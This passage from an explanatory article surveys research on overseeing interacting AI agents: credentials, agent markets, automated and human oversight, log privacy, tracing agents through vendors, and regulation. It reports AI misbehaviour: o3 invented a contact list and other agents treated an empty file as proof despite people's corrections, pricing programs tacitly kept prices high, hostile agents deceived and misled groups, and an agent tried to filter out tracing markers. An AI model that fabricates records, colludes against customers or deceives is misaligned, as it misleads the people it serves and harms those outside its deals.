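Shared infrastructure can also become a single point of failure. If agents had to check every ID with one central service, an outage would stop all their deals. Credentials that agents can verify without the service avoid this, but it is hard to tell everyone when one is no longer valid. Current decentralized systems therefore issue credentials that expire quickly, according to Reid and colleagues. An agent with a one-hour credential could keep trading for up to an hour during an outage, but a thief could also use a stolen credential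 for up to an hour. Frequent renewal suits agents doing short tasks better than agents that run for months.

Stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms is harder still. Each operator can halt only its own platform, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that did so. Reid and colleagues know of no standards body that has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt.

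### Markets instead of a central plan

An ID shows who owns an agent but not which of two agents should get the last hotel room. Economists in the 20th century faced a larger version of this question when they debated whether a central planner could run an economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarizes the debate. Ludwig von Mises argued that without market prices, planners couldn't rationally compare ways of producing goods. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself and adjust them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared.

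Friedrich Hayek thought the harder problem was finding the necessary information. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains his argument, from a 1945 essay, that no single mind has all the knowledge needed to allocate resources well. That knowledge is spread across society in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and it often changes too quickly to collect and use.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose markets in which AI agents bid for resources on their users' behalf. They expect that weighing the preferences of very many users would easily exceed any single coordinator's capacity.

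In one example, two assistants want the same vacation rental for the same dates. Suppose assistant A is first in line, and the rental is worth 30 credits to its user and 60 to assistant B's user. If B pays A 45 credits to give up its place, both users are 15 credits better off. A can spend the credits on something its user wants more. Neither assistant has to explain that one user loves the beach and the other needs a bus stop nearby, because the price carries enough information for them to agree.

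In the same market, an assistant that has no use for the rental could get in line first and sell its place to B for up to 60 credits. This would be a profitable version of the empty bookings in San Francisco. A deposit that the assistant loses if it doesn't use its booking might discourage this, but someone would have to impose and collect it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits, so that rich users can't outbid everyone else. The aim is a result in which no user would prefer another's purchases and remaining credits to their own. The agents can still differ in skill, though, and early studies found that more capable agents negotiate better deals.

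Markets can also fail when every participant is competent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations that adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by about 36%, although the programs had no way to communicate. Each program could learn from its rivals' prices that undercutting them was unprofitable. Automated trading can make markets unstable, and it contributed to the 2010 "flash crash," which temporarily erased about $1 trillion in U.S. stock value.

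Tomašev and colleagues propose combining markets with central oversight. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity, a second automated level could freeze an account or a transaction, and human experts would handle the most difficult cases. The proposal is therefore compatible with Chan and colleagues' infrastructure. Prices would determine who gets what, while a coordinator would identify agents and intervene when something went wrong.

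Hayek's argument applies most directly to a coordinator that plans. It has less force against one that only checks IDs or stops runaway agents, since these tasks need much less knowledge. AI may also weaken the argument somewhat, because software can report its state far more easily than a factory manager can write down years of experience. But easier reporting doesn't give competing owners a reason to tell a planner the truth.

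### What anyone has measured

*Virtual Agent Economies* mentions a mathematical model of road traffic by Geffner and colleagues, in which a planner that directly controls most of the vehicles can't find a strategy that both serves each participant's own interest and withstands competition. In that model, getting the best overall result requires several competing planners. Other models support central coordination. In Levin and colleagues' third network, drivers who each chose the fastest route for themselves created a long queue that a coordinator could have prevented.

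*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares a central planner with market agents in an economic simulation. The planner has direct access to data on production capacity, labor and the links between industries, so it doesn't face the problem Hayek described, of gathering knowledge that is dispersed among many people. The market agents don't use these data in the same way, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves its comparison of information incomplete.

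Neither comparison tests where to place oversight of AI agents. Reid, Chan, Tomašev and their colleagues all argue from analogies, known failures and other people's experiments. They don't measure how the same agents would perform under central, distributed and mixed oversight. The experiments on centralized and decentralized teams don't show this either, because the agents in each team shared one owner and one goal. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials, for example with a city's autonomous delivery vehicles.

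### The case for fewer interacting agents

Another way to make oversight easier is to have fewer agents interact. Agents that each pass a safety test can still fail together, because some failures arise only from their interaction. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and that the same starting point doesn't always lead to the same result.

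One reported case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with its name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, more than eight hours each, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

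A single agent might also have invented the list, but it would not have had three other agents to confirm it. Using models from different companies didn't help. Testing o3 alone could not have shown how the other agents would react.

Joint tests would show more, but their results go out of date. A booking agent may pass a test against a few rivals and, six months later, compete with dozens that have learned new tactics.

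A single system that acts for everyone would have fewer connections to monitor than separate agents do. But all users would depend on it, and competing companies would have to trust it with their budgets and plans. Where owners won't accept that, the remaining choice is whether their agents interact under any rules.

The argument is more persuasive as advice about individual tasks. Reid and colleagues recommend considering whether a fixed sequence of steps could do the job without an autonomous agent. A company can also limit what its agent can do on the open internet. If a customer-service agent can look up orders but can't issue refunds, a stranger's agent can't talk it into issuing one. A person then has to handle the refunds.

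### Agents that can cooperate

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that well-designed individual agents will produce good results together. Developers usually train and test a model on data that doesn't react to it, but once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to what it does. The more it exploits a pattern in their behavior, the more reason they have to change that behavior, and the pattern then disappears. In San Francisco, for example, empty bookings stopped working once the restaurants began to overbook.

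They conclude that AI systems must take part in cooperation, which they define as the continuing process of settling on arrangements that work for everyone involved. This process can include competition. They want tests in which the other parties adapt, and they want developers to design institutions along with the agents. They don't think making models more capable, or training cooperation as one more skill, will be enough.

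Other evidence suggests that general ability isn't enough. In the experiment where teams gained by sharing information, o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini.

However, willingness to cooperate can make agents easy to exploit. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which one persuasive, hostile agent joined a debate and reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a game where players try to identify a hidden adversary, agents playing the deceiver won 70% of the time, whereas competent human players would win about equally often on either side. To cooperate safely, an agent must therefore be able to recognize when others are not cooperating.

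Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others, as when pricing programs together keep prices high at their customers' expense. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about devices that let agents make binding promises, since people left out of an agreement may be harmed by it. Competent agents would make a coordinator's work easier, but someone would still have to protect the people outside the agreement.

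### What a coordinator would have to record

To find out why the server purchase went wrong, an investigator would need records of both agents' actions and messages, the information they had at each step, and the person each one acted for. The same kinds of records for a personal assistant could show where its user travels, what they can afford and whom they meet.

Chan and colleagues warn that a leak of activity logs tied to agent IDs could show attackers which users are worth targeting and which services their agents visit most. Less anonymity could also deter whistleblowers. For this reason, Chan and colleagues don't think every agent should be linked to a legal identity.

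Several proposals limit who learns the user's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent through its vendor, without registering all agents in advance or constantly exposing their owners' identities. An investigator places a marker, some distinctive content, where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its records for that marker. In tests with agents that weren't trying to hide, simple markers worked almost perfectly. More elaborate markers survived paraphrasing, and an agent that tried to filter them out did worse at its own task.

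Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using them in negotiations. A buyer's agent could prove that it can pay $14,000 without revealing that its limit is $20,000, which the seller could use to demand more.

| Method | What the other agent learns | Who could still identify the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
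| Public ID linked to the owner | Who the owner is | Everyone the agent deals with |
| Intermediary | That a real person or company is responsible | The intermediary and anyone authorized to ask it |
| Tracing through the vendor | Nothing about the owner | The vendor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One fact, such as that the buyer can pay | Possibly whoever issued the credential behind the proof |

Tracing still requires the vendor to keep searchable records, and tracing can't find an agent that someone runs on their own computer without a vendor. Proofs hide a number, but an agent's behavior can still reveal it. If the buyer's agent rejects $16,000 and quickly accepts $14,000, the seller learns roughly what the buyer's limit is. Reid and colleagues note that agents often give away private information just by being helpful, for instance by passing on a third person's availability.

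How much information a coordinator needs depends on its task. To settle a dispute over a purchase, it needs both companies' records of that purchase, which the companies can keep to themselves until the dispute arises. Detecting secret price-fixing requires continually comparing many companies' prices, but the coordinator could do this without seeing customers' names or the agents' reasoning.

Tomašev and colleagues also want a tamper-proof record of everything agents do. Such a record is good evidence, but nobody could delete a user's data from it. Storing only a cryptographic fingerprint of each log in the permanent record would reduce this conflict, because the log itself could then be deleted after a set period.

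### Laws, standards and registries

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act is poorly suited to them. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not in that category. The EU has also postponed those requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

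The Act does require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues think agent IDs could become part of that notice. From the notice alone, a person would learn that the other party is a machine but not who owns it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that future laws could even ban transactions with unregistered agents.

Technical standards for digital IDs and credentials are already mature, according to Reid and colleagues. Agents lack a widely trusted organization to issue their IDs and credentials. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates needed for secure connections until Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. A company that runs agents can give IDs to its own agents but has little reason to give them to anyone else's, and people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer.

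*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for shared infrastructure for agents, and describes the means of detecting and remedying harmful behavior as less mature than the rest of that infrastructure.

Payment companies have moved faster within their own networks. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorize an agent to make purchases. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time.

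Broader registries are at an earlier stage. Project NANDA at MIT is building a federated registry, in which many institutions would list agents and rate them on accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that if these ratings come from agents' reports about each other, the agents could inflate them, and no single operator would be responsible for correcting them.
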